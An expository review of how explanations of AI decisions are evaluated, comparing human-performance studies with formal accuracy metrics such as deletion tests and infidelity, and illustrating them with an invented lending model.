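# Judging explanations of AI decisions: by human performance, by direct assessment, and by accuracy and meaningfulness

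## Explanations of AI decisions and two ways of judging them

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. When a lender's model rejects a loan application or a hospital's model flags a scan as suspicious, the applicant or doctor may want to know why, and sometimes has a legal right to an answer. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as laws that require decisions, including automated ones, to come with information about the reasoning behind them.

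Researchers have many methods for explaining AI decisions but much less agreement on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Timo Speith reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explainable systems, according to *Explainability in Focus*, a research seminar report (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025). In most evaluation procedures, researchers either give the explanation to people who have a task to do and measure how well they do it, or examine the explanation itself. However it is evaluated, a good explanation should be true to the system, and its reader should understand it. An explanation can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

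### What an explanation is, and the forms it takes

Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". The output is whatever the system delivers, such as the approval or denial of a loan application, and the process is the design, data and workflow behind it. They deliberately keep the definition broad. It covers even false or unreadable explanations, so whether an explanation is good is a separate question.

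The example throughout is a small invented lender. Its model gives an applicant 2 points for a steady income, 1 point for a long account history and 4 points for an address in a favoured postcode, and approves anyone with 5 points or more. Ana has only the steady income, so she scores 2 and the model refuses her.

The simplest explanation is the model itself. Anyone who can add can read the lender's score sheet. It shows why Ana failed, and also that nobody gets a loan without the right postcode, because income and account history together make only 3 points. Phillips and colleagues call such models "self-interpretable" and give decision trees and regression models as common examples.

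A large neural network has no such sheet. For models that people cannot read directly, researchers use post-hoc explanations, which usually come from separate software that queries the model and describes what it does. One type, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Ana's attribution might be income +2, account history 0, postcode 0. These numbers are correct, but she can learn almost nothing about the refusal from them, because they compare her with an applicant who has no points. If she is compared with an applicant who has full points, a score of 7, the attribution becomes income 0, account history −1, postcode −4, and the reason for the refusal is clear. Both versions give her score of 2 when added to the comparison applicant's score. Because the attribution depends on the comparison, SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory,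 has to fix a default value for each feature. LIME, another common method, sends the model many inputs close to the one in question, fits a simple model to the outputs and uses that model's feature weights as the attribution. For images, the attribution is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. Ana's would be that the model would have approved her if she had lived in a favoured postcode. That would have given her 6 points. No other single change would have been enough, since a long account history would have brought her only to 3. The counterfactual leaves most of the model hidden, including whether and how much her account history counts. Often several quite different counterfactuals are true of the same case, and most methods give the user just one.

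An explanation can also be ordinary written text from a clerk, a template or a language model. Suppose the lender writes to Ana, "We refused your application because your account history is too short." This explanation is clear and plausible, but it is wrong about the model, which would have refused her even with a long history.

The letter fails on explanation accuracy, which Phillips and colleagues define as correctly reflecting the reason for the output or the system's process. It does well on meaningfulness, which they define as being understood by the intended recipient.

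### The two routes

In performance-focused evaluation, researchers judge an explanation by how well people carry out a task when they have it. The lender could give one group of refused applicants the counterfactual, a second group the attribution and a third group nothing, then ask everyone which single change would have won approval, and compare the shares of right answers. Or it could give explanations to half of its credit officers, let all of them overrule the model, and count how many of the resulting loans the borrowers repay. In both studies, the researchers infer the explanation's quality from its effect on people's results, so participants don't have to give an opinion of it.

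In explanation-focused evaluation, researchers judge the explanation itself by comparing it with other explanations, collecting ratings of it, or testing it against a formal criterion. The lender could show applicants two letters and ask which is better, or ask them to rate one letter from 1 to 5. It could also use a computer instead of human raters to check whether the feature with the largest number in the attribution changes the score most.

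When it is unclear which kind a study is, it can be classified by what would raise its final score. The study is performance-focused if the score rises when people do the task better, and explanation-focused if it rises when the explanation has more of some property or people think more highly of the explanation.

The two names are descriptions, not established terms, but other papers make similar distinctions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, separates "explanation-grounded" measures of an explanation's own properties from "effects-grounded" measures of its impact on users and outcomes. Research on computer-generated text has a similar, older distinction. The evaluation questionnaire in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on whether one sentence preserves the legal meaning of another, defines an evaluation as extrinsic if it assesses a text by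 its effect on something outside the system, such as a user's performance at a task, and intrinsic if it ignores such effects. Neither pair matches the two names exactly. The survey's "effects" include changes in how much users trust a system, which can happen without users doing any task.

The choice between these two ways of judging explanations can change a study's verdict. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), users received actionable explanations, "placebic" ones (which look like explanations but carry no useful information) or none. The actionable explanations significantly raised users' scores on the task, although some comparisons, including one with no explanation, were not statistically significant. Users' survey answers did not show this difference. The paper concludes that a study using only surveys might have found the placebic explanations as good as the actionable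 ones, and both no better than no explanation.

### Cases near the line

In forward simulation, the most awkward case, participants get an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output. For example, the lender's model gives 5 points to an applicant with a long account history and a favoured postcode but no steady income, and approves the application. A participant with the score sheet can work this out, but one who has seen only Ana's counterfactual must guess. The right answer is "approve", even if the participant thinks it reckless to lend to someone without a steady income.

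In forward simulation, participants try to predict the model's output. This is performance-focused evaluation under the definition above, because it scores participants' answers, not the explanation itself. But hardly anyone outside a laboratory needs to predict an output they could simply look at. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, call predicting the AI a "proxy task" and distinguish it from actual decision-making. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, go further and group the ability to predict a model's output with faithfulness scores and users' own appraisals, as substitutes for asking what the explanation is for. Although forward simulation still measures people's performance, their objection is a good reason to separate it from decision tasks, in which people make a real or realistic decision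 with the help of the AI's output and explanation.

In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) point out that participants in forward simulation can predict correctly only if the explanation is true to the model and they understand it, so a high score is evidence of both. (One might add that a low score does not show which was missing.) They also warn that people can do well without understanding much. In their own questionnaire, participants predict whether a neural network will label five consecutive actions by a student as "gaming the system", which means exploiting the learning software. The inputs appear as a grid of features named v01 to v24. A careful participant can do well by matching patterns in the grid, with no idea what the model is for.

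Deletion tests measure "performance", which can be confusing because the performance is the model's, not a person's. The tester removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output shifts. Ben, for example, has all three advantages and scores 7. Without the postcode he drops to 3 and loses the loan, but without either of the other two he keeps it, so an attribution that ranks the postcode first passes. The test is explanation-focused because it checks whether the explanation picked out the right feature, and no person has a task to perform.

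Satisfaction ratings are explanation-focused, no matter how many people take part, because participants only report what they think of an explanation and don't perform a task with it. This can be easy to miss when the question is about usefulness. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 participants ranked three explanations for each of 40 factual claims on five criteria, including helpfulness, which meant that the explanation offers information that aids readers in fact-checking the claim. The ranking shows which explanation participants believed would help a fact-checker. To learn whether it does help, researchers would have to compare how many claims people judge correctly with and without it.

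Trust is hard to assign to either route. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) compared fifteen earlier surveys and found only four criteria in more than half of them: performance, appropriate trust, explanation satisfaction and fidelity (how closely the explanation matches the model). Performance belongs to the performance-focused route, and satisfaction and fidelity belong to the other. If Ana answers a questionnaire about how far she trusts the lender's model, she is describing her attitude to the system, not doing a task or rating an explanation. But trust belongs to performance-focused evaluation when researchers observe it in behaviour, for instance by counting how often credit officers follow the model when it is wrong.

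The last case removes the person and keeps the task. A researcher can train a program on exactly the information that a credit officer would see, have it decide the loans, and score its decisions. Guo and colleagues work with an idealised version of such a stand-in, a perfectly rational agent. The agent receives a signal *v* (any information about the case), updates its probabilities for the true state of the world *s* (say, whether the borrower will repay), and takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility *u*. Its average result over all signals of a given kind is

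R(V) = E_v [ max_a E[ u(a, s) | v ] ].

No human or machine with the same signals can do better on average than R(V). If the agent already sees all the features and the model's prediction, adding any explanation computed from them leaves R unchanged, because the explanation can only rearrange information the agent already has. An agent that knows Ana's income, history and postcode, and how each bears on repayment, learns nothing from a note about her postcode. Real officers may learn something, because people do not extract all the information in front of them. As Guo and colleagues put it, giving someone an explanation assumes that the person is not perfectly rational.

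The agent can still compare explanations if it sees them without the features. In a medical example about whether to order an invasive biopsy, with data that include radiographs, Guo and colleagues found that the agent got more information about the disease from explanations based on similar patients' cases than from LIME or SHAP attributions. They caution that such a ranking may not match how useful the explanations are in practice. That caution seems right for software stand-ins in general. Tests with them measure how much usable information an explanation holds, which makes them a low-effort way to forecast a performance-focused result, but that result is defined by how well people do, and the tests involve no people.

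A newer variant uses language models as participants. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, doubt that this will produce meaningful results, because each setting in which people use explanations is too rich and particular. Their objection is more about the settings than about the models available in 2024, so stronger models would not obviously resolve it.

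### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels

Many researchers sort evaluations into the three levels proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which run from the most realistic and expensive to the cheapest.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the explanation, and researchers check whether they catch more errors. The lender would run the test with its own credit officers working on actual files. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include explanations by humans as a baseline, and they rate the evidence highly because the experiment "directly tests the objective that the system is built for".

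Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, but on a simplified task. Lay participants can replace specialists, which makes studies larger and cheaper. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples. In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, the same question as in the example of Ana's refusal.

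Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for explanation quality. It involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once human experiments have shown that the property matters. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

Dividing evaluations by whether they involve humans is different from dividing them by whether they measure performance or judge the explanation itself. Speith found that taxonomies often centre on the first division, between human-based and mathematical methods. Sokol and Vogt describe the same division between user-based and heuristic-based metrics, which they match loosely to the scheme's three levels. But the human-grounded level includes both forced choice and forward simulation, and a paper could call either one a "user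 study". Participants in a forced choice never have to use either explanation, and Pinto and Paquette think the method only roughly measures plausibility (how well an explanation fits people's intuitions) and does not test faithfulness to the model at all. Participants in a forward simulation do have to use the explanation, and they get the answer wrong if it is false or incomprehensible.

Crossing the two divisions gives four groups:

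| | People take part | No people take part |
|---|---|---|
| **The score measures how well someone does a task** | Decision tasks, forward simulation, counterfactual simulation | A software agent does the task in a person's place |
| **The score measures the explanation** | Forced choice, rankings, satisfaction ratings | Deletion tests, counts of features, automated comparison with a reference explanation |

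The comparison in the bottom right corner does not have to be crude. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a test for AI systems that investigate the inner workings of other models. The test checks whether such a system can reproduce human researchers' explanations from six published studies of what particular components of a language model do. People wrote the reference explanations, but nobody has to judge or use the new ones. The paper gives the cost of human judgment as the reason for this design.

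Much of the field's work falls in the bottom row. According to the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, many papers on explainable AI never define a task that the explanation should help with. Some derive guarantees that an explanation is faithful to the model, and others report whether people say they find it intuitive.

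## Judging an explanation by how well people perform with it

In a performance-focused study, participants may predict the model's output, make a decision with the model's help, or learn from the model and then work alone. Each task needs its own control group, and a better score means something different in each.

### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, the score is the share of the model's outputs that participants predict correctly. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) ran the test in four phases. Participants first studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. After a second learning phase with explanations, they predicted the outputs for the same inputs again. The effect of the explanations is the second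 score minus the first.

The first round of predictions serves as the control, which researchers need because people can often predict a model fairly well without any explanation. If the lender refuses three applicants in four, a participant who always answers "refuse" is right 75% of the time. But participants might do better in the second round even without explanations, because they have had more practice and have already seen the test inputs. Researchers could measure this improvement with a separate group that goes through all four phases without explanations.

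Researchers also have to decide which cases to explain. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares two ways of putting a model's reasons into words, describes a version of the test in which participants see an explanation while they predict. If the explanation is about the case they are predicting, it can reveal the answer. Anyone who knows the lender's pass mark of 5 could predict Ben's approval from an attribution that adds up to 7, without learning anything about other applicants. Hase and Bansal put the explanations in the learning phase, so participants had to apply what they had learned to the test.

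In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, the model's output and a changed version of the input, and predict the output for the changed version. Hase and Bansal again used two rounds with the same inputs, usually 32, but in the second round participants also saw explanations of the model's outputs for the original inputs. Because this was the only difference, the first round is a closer control than in their forward test, although participants still saw each input twice. Hase and Bansal collected 1,103 responses in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test.

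*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives a formal definition of what this test measures. A person reads an explanation *e* of the model's output for an input *x*, then considers another input *x′*. The person's inference about the model's output for *x′* is h_e(x′). If the explanation gives them no basis for an inference, h_e(x′) = ⊥. The paper asks for explanations that are general, meaning that they let people infer outputs for inputs other than *x*, and precise, meaning that those inferences match the model *M*. One way to write precision is

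P[ h_e(x′) = M(x′) | h_e(x′) ≠ ⊥ ].

An explanation can meet one requirement without the other, as Ana's refusal shows. The lender's score sheet is both general and precise, because she can use it to work out the result for any applicant. The counterfactual about her postcode is precise but not general, because it gives the right answer if she lived in a favoured postcode but no answer for most other changes. The false letter about her short account history is imprecise, because it would lead her to wrongly expect the model to approve her once her history was longer.

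*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures the gain from an explanation as people's accuracy in predicting the model with it minus their accuracy without it. A negative result means that the explanation misled people. A result near zero could mean that the explanation was useless or that people could already predict the model.

A gain in either kind of simulation shows that people know more about how the model behaves, including where it goes wrong, but they may still be unable to use this knowledge in a decision. Even within simulation, the result depends on what researchers ask. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 people to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and used a system that advised a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. Participants studied 18 situations with the system's advice. One group also got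 "if... then" rules, another got similar past cases, and a control group got no explanation. In 30 new situations, everyone had to predict the advice and name the factor that decided it. Participants who had seen the rules were clearly better at naming the factor, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice. The task may have been too easy to reveal much, since even the control group named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

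### Making decisions with the AI's help

In a decision task, the score is how often people decide correctly, or how good the results are. The explanation has to help them tell when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. In their second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 new participants the same kind of insulin advice, but a third of it was wrong. During the learning phase, participants found out after each decision whether they had been right. They then made 30 more decisions with the advice, and everyone except the control group also got an explanation.

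Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, though the difference for the rules was barely significant (p = 0.049), and only after the researchers excluded an outlier. Neither kind significantly increased the number of correct decisions. If the researchers had measured only how often people accepted the advice, they could have counted both explanations as a success.

The control group has to see the AI's output without the explanation. Comparing only with people who have no AI would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the output. Suppose credit officers make 60 right decisions out of 100 on their own, 75 when they see the output of the lender's model, and 76 when they also see an explanation. The last group made 16 more right decisions than officers working alone, but the explanation added only one of them.

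Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe two studies with the right control, which is the model's score without an explanation. In one, professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases with the score alone or with added explanations from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter. None of the explanations improved their decisions. In the other, participants matched documents in a simplified version of choosing reviewers for scientific papers. They made significantly worse decisions with highlights from popular explanation methods than with the score alone. They did best with a tool that highlighted passages the two documents had in common, although it explained nothing about the model. This result supports giving people information relevant to their task, even if it doesn't explain the AI.

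The choice of control group also makes a large difference in the wider literature. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which tested people on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is genuine. Haag reported standardised mean differences, which are the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). People given AI output and an explanation scored 0.52 higher on this measure than people with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,589 participants), but only 0.09 higher than people given the AI output alone (0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these effects would be about 5 points and 1 point.

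Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which came mainly from poor reporting of how researchers had assigned people to groups. In the comparison with AI output alone, low-risk studies had an average effect of 0.05, which was not significant, compared with 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero (−0.01 to 0.15). Haag's standard for low risk was also somewhat lenient, because it allowed studies whose only problem was that they had not published a plan in advance.

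Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation (p = 0.49). Feature attributions had a small significant effect of 0.11 over AI output alone. The effects of example-based explanations (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) were not significant. The estimate for counterfactuals is too uncertain (−0.26 to 0.21) to conclude that attributions work and counterfactuals don't. Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance also seems slightly too strong, because an estimate this uncertain doesn't rule out a difference.

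The meta-analysis does not cover simulation, because Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output. Haag also excluded studies that gave explanations only after a task, to help people with the next one.

### Practising with explanations, then working alone

In a teaching task, people practise with explanations and are then scored on how well they do the task without help. The control group must get the same practice and see the same right answers, since people also learn from seeing their mistakes. A higher score than the control group's shows that the explanations gave people knowledge they could apply to new cases. An explanation that only persuades people to accept the AI's advice can't produce this gain, because the test includes no advice.

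*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used this design to compare actionable explanations, placebic explanations and no explanations. Participants chose the age at which people should start claiming US Social Security, the public pension, to get the highest total payout. The researchers recruited 189 participants online and put 63 in each group. In 10 practice scenarios, participants chose the ages and then saw the best ages and the size of their errors. The actionable group also got a reason, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later because the monthly payments would be higher. The placebic group got a sentence that only repeated the answer, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. All three groups then worked through 10 new scenarios without explanations.

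| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, the actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025), but not than the group without explanations (p = 0.073). The actionable group also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than both the placebic group (p = 0.0075) and the group without explanations (p = 0.036). The two measures can give different results because the bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so larger errors did not reduce it further. According to the paper's abstract, the actionable group outperformed both other groups on objective measures, but its advantage over the group without explanations was significant only for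 the bonus.

The placebic explanations were no better than no explanations. Shymanski and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is too small to matter. They counted errors as equivalent if the averages were less than half a year apart, and the placebic group and the group without explanations met this standard. This is better evidence that the placebic explanations had no effect than a non-significant difference alone would be.

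Participants' opinions distinguished the explanations less clearly. The actionable and placebic groups were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers could establish neither a difference nor equivalence on the other two scales, which measured satisfaction with the practice section and the perceived power of the explanations.

*Beyond Satisfaction* is easy to confuse with *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, which has the same authors and the same three conditions but reports a separate, earlier experiment. In the earlier experiment, online workers practised two chess tactics, the fork and the pin, and then solved puzzles without explanations. The final test data came from 70 people, after the researchers discarded unfinished attempts and those with too many mistakes. Discarding attempts for mistakes is risky because it selects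 participants by how well they did, but the exclusions removed about 44% of the test attempts in every group, so they probably didn't favour any one group.

The chess experiment also shows why researchers should test people after the help has ended. During practice, the placebic group had the highest average score of the three groups and did significantly better than the group without explanations. In the test, its average fell by 21% to the lowest, while the actionable group's average rose slightly. Practice scores alone would have ranked the placebic explanations first.

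In both experiments, researchers wrote the explanations themselves and made sure the actionable ones contained something useful. The results show that people can learn from an informative explanation, but not that LIME, SHAP or a language model would supply one.

### How much could the explanation have helped?

When a study finds little or no gain, the explanation may be poor, people may have ignored a good one, or the task may have left them little to gain. Guo and colleagues propose three quantities to separate these possibilities. The first two use their perfectly rational agent, whose best average score with information V is R(V). The third comes from an experiment with people.

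The *theoretic value of explanation* is R(X) − R(∅), where R(X) is the agent's best score using everything in the case file, X, and R(∅) is its best score knowing only how common each outcome is. This difference is the most that using the file could add to the score of a policy that treats every case alike. It is a property of the task and is the same for every explanation, because an ideal explanation would help people use everything in the file. For a particular explanation Z, seen without the file, the gain is R(Z) − R(∅).

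The *human-complementary value* is R(X) − R(H), where H stands for the decisions people make without the explanation and R(H) is the agent's best score when it has only those decisions. The difference is small if people already use nearly everything in the file. For a particular explanation, the corresponding quantity is R(H and Z) − R(H), the gain in the agent's best score from adding the explanation to those decisions.

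The *behavioural value* of an explanation is the average score of people who see it minus the average score of people who don't. When researchers assign people to the two groups at random, this difference is the explanation's causal effect on their decisions.

Suppose the lender's reviewers check 100 refusals, of which 30 are wrong. If they uphold all of them, they make 70 right decisions, so R(∅) is 70. An explanation flags 25 of the wrong refusals and 10 of the right ones as doubtful. If the reviewers override every flagged case, they correct 25 wrong refusals and uphold 60 right ones, making 85 right decisions. The attainable gain from the explanation alone is therefore 15 points.

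Now suppose that real reviewers uphold every decision when they don't have the explanation, and override only 60% of the flagged cases when they do, at the same rate for wrong and right refusals. They correct 15 wrong refusals and reverse 6 right ones, so they make 70 + 15 − 6 = 79 right decisions, a realised gain of 9 points. They lose the other 6 points by leaving flagged cases alone, so the lender might do better to train them than to buy another explanation method.

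The reviewers could also make 95 right decisions instead of 85 by using the files to separate the 25 wrong refusals from the 10 right ones. If that is the best anyone can do with the files, R(X) is 95 and the theoretic value is 25 points, 15 of which come from the flags alone.

A more experienced team might not benefit from the same explanation. Suppose that, without it, they already overturn 20 of the 25 wrong refusals it would flag and none of the right ones, making 90 right decisions in total. The flagged refusals they uphold are 5 wrong ones and 10 right ones, so overturning those too would reduce the total to 85. A trial might even find that the flags make this team's decisions worse.

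The value also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If wrongly approving a loan costs three times as much as wrongly refusing one, overriding all the flagged cases saves 25 units and loses 30. Without the files, the best policy is then to uphold every refusal, so the flags alone are worth nothing. Since the costs are often unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of costs and using the worst case.

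In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends checking the theoretic value, then the human-complementary value, before running an experiment with explanations. For the second check, people only need to make decisions without the explanation. If either value is small, researchers can look for a more suitable task before they spend money on a trial.

Guo and colleagues tested the framework on two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, which they didn't do very well on their own. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and similar examples raised it by 8 points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effects of four kinds of explanation ranged from −2 to +1 points. Based on the framework, a possible reason for the difference is that most of the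 explanations in the second task contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect.

Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted the failure in the second task before the study took place. This is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were known, and two experiments are not much evidence. In the hotel study, heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points (3 to 10), so much of the gain from the LIME heatmaps may not have depended on which words they highlighted. Detecting this requires a control group that sees an empty or random explanation rather than no explanation.

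The measured gain can be larger than the theoretic value. If the lender's reviewers made 55 right decisions without the explanation and 85 with it, they would gain 30 points, although the theoretic value is only 25. This can happen when people start out below R(∅). Here, the reviewers would have started out overriding so many sound refusals that they did worse than if they had upheld every refusal. Guo and colleagues see such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because just telling people how common wrong refusals are would also have helped.

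### Objections to performance-focused evaluation

Performance-focused studies are time-consuming. The fraud analysts in Chen and Talwalkar's example had to take time from their normal work, and few companies can spare specialists to test every new explanation method. Chen and Talwalkar propose screening methods first with programs that stand in for people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes the procedure for forward simulation. Researchers collect many inputs, generate an explanation of the model's output for each, and train a program to predict the output from the input and the explanation. They train another program on the inputs alone as a baseline. In the fraud case, according to Chen and Talwalkar, the results from programs trained to spot fraudulent purchases agreed with the negative findings from the analysts. They recommend using the method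 to choose which explanations to test on people.

Such screening can miss explanations that help people indirectly. Guo and colleagues give the example of a summary of the model's accuracy that is the same for every case. If the lender told its officers that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants, this would not help a program predict which of them will repay. But an officer who has met the applicant might rightly rely more on her own judgment.

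Another objection is that the results depend on the task and the people. They do, and the experienced reviewers above show how much. Haag argues that an explanation helps when its form suits the mental work the task requires, so the same type may help in one task and get in the way in another. Calling an explanation good is therefore incomplete without saying for whom and for what. Results that reflect this dependence are harder to generalise, but they can describe more accurately what an explanation does.

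Researchers can limit this dependence through their choice of participants. Van der Waa and colleagues recruited people without diabetes, because patients differ in what they know and some have misconceptions about the disease. This made the comparison between explanations cleaner but less informative about patients. They advise researchers to choose participants according to the purpose of the study, so a company about to release an insulin adviser would recruit patients.

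A more serious problem is that the effects may be too small to detect. With two equal groups, researchers need roughly 15.7/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of finding a standardised effect *d* at the usual 5% significance level. For Haag's average effect of 0.09, that is about 1,900 people per group. The Social Security study had 63 people per group, enough to detect effects of about 0.5, and the insulin experiments had 15, enough to detect only effects of about 1. So when van der Waa and colleagues found no significant improvement in decisions, they could not rule out an improvement several times larger than Haag's average.

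Pooling studies helps, as Haag's meta-analysis shows, though it also pools their flaws. Equivalence tests also help, because they require researchers to say in advance which differences would be too small to matter. Guo and colleagues' answer is to pick tasks in which the explanation could make a large difference, so that a small study could detect it. This is sensible for testing whether a method can ever work, but it would overstate how much explanations help in ordinary use, where tasks aren't chosen this way.

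Finally, a performance score can be based on the wrong goal. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the AI explains that the physics department treats women badly, she might enrol anyway out of indignation, and for good reasons of her own. A score based on expected regret would show that the explanation made her decision worse. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanations should cover cases in which researchers have misjudged what the decision is about, but she doubted that much of the existing research with vague goals explores them.

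## Judging an explanation against formal criteria

Formal criteria let researchers score explanations without recruiting participants. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use such criteria and sorted the criteria into 41 groups. They also point out a problem with relying on human inspection. If the saliency map for a photo of a bird highlights something odd, a person can't tell whether the model used the wrong part of the picture or the explanation method failed. Researchers have to test the explanation against the model to find out.

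Most of these tests try to measure how accurate an explanation is. They apply mainly to feature attributions, since written explanations need different tests. Experiments are needed to find out whether a good score means that people will do better with the explanation.

Two attributions for Ben, who has all three advantages and scores 7, show how the tests work:

| | Income | Account history | Postcode |
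|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution A | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Attribution B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A matches the lender's score sheet, and B swaps the last two numbers. A good test of explanation accuracy should therefore prefer A.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) scores saliency maps with a deletion test and an insertion test. In the deletion test, the tester removes pixels in batches and, after each batch, records the probability that the model still assigns to its original answer. The earlier this probability falls, the smaller the area under the resulting curve and the better the map. In the insertion test, the tester starts with an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

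For Ben, the tester can remove a feature by setting it to "no". In A's order (postcode, income, history), his score goes 7, 3, 1, 0. In B's order (history, income, postcode), it goes 7, 6, 4, 0. If each step has a width of 1 and straight lines join the points, the areas are

A: (7+3)/2 + (3+1)/2 + (1+0)/2 = 7.5

B: (7+6)/2 + (6+4)/2 + (4+0)/2 = 13.5

A has the smaller area, so it wins. It also wins the insertion test, where the larger area wins, with 13.5 to B's 7.5.

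Both tests use only the order of the features. An attribution of 20 for income, 10 for history and 40 for postcode would score the same as A, although its numbers are ten times too large.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also tests the numbers. The tester changes the input, uses the attribution to predict how much the output will change, and compares the prediction with the real change:

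INFD(Φ, f, x) = E_I [ ( IᵀΦ(f, x) − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the input and Φ is the attribution. *I* is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. IᵀΦ, the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution, is the predicted change in the output. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

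Suppose the tester codes each of Ben's advantages as 1 and deletes one feature at a time, with equal probability. His score falls by 2 without the income, 1 without the history and 4 without the postcode. A's numbers match these falls, so its infidelity is 0. B's number for income is correct, but its other two are each off by 3, so its infidelity is (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6. The attribution with numbers ten times too large, which did as well as A in the deletion test, has an infidelity of 567.

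The result depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester deletes all three features at once, B predicts a fall of 7 and Ben's score does fall by 7, so B's infidelity is 0, the same as A's. This test is weak but commonly required. An online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists it under "completeness", which means that the attributions should add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, an input that stands for missing information.

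Yeh and colleagues also proved that several well-known attribution methods have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution approaches the model's gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. For a particular distribution over groups of features, the best attribution is the set of game-theoretic values on which SHAP is based. Yeh and colleagues present this as an advantage because one measure connects many methods, but it also means that the tester's choice of changes may determine which method scores best. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object to tests of this kind because, with suitable changes, such a test can copy SHAP or LIME exactly and give that method a perfect score.

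### What replaces a deleted feature

Most models can't process an input with a gap in it, so the tester has to replace the deleted feature with something. The replacement may be black, grey or blurred pixels in an image, or a "no" or the most common answer in a loan application.

Suppose most of the lender's applicants live in a favoured postcode but have neither a steady income nor a long account history, and the tester replaces each deleted value with the most common one. Deleting Ben's postcode now leaves his score unchanged. In A's order his score goes 7, 7, 5, 4, with an area of 17.5. In B's order it goes 7, 6, 4, 4, with an area of 15.5. B's smaller area means it wins, although neither the model nor the attributions have changed.

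The reversal happens because A compares Ben with an applicant who has no points, while the test now compares him with one who has 4. The tester can avoid this mismatch by using the explanation method's baseline. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026) that using different baselines for the explanation and the test can bias the evaluation.

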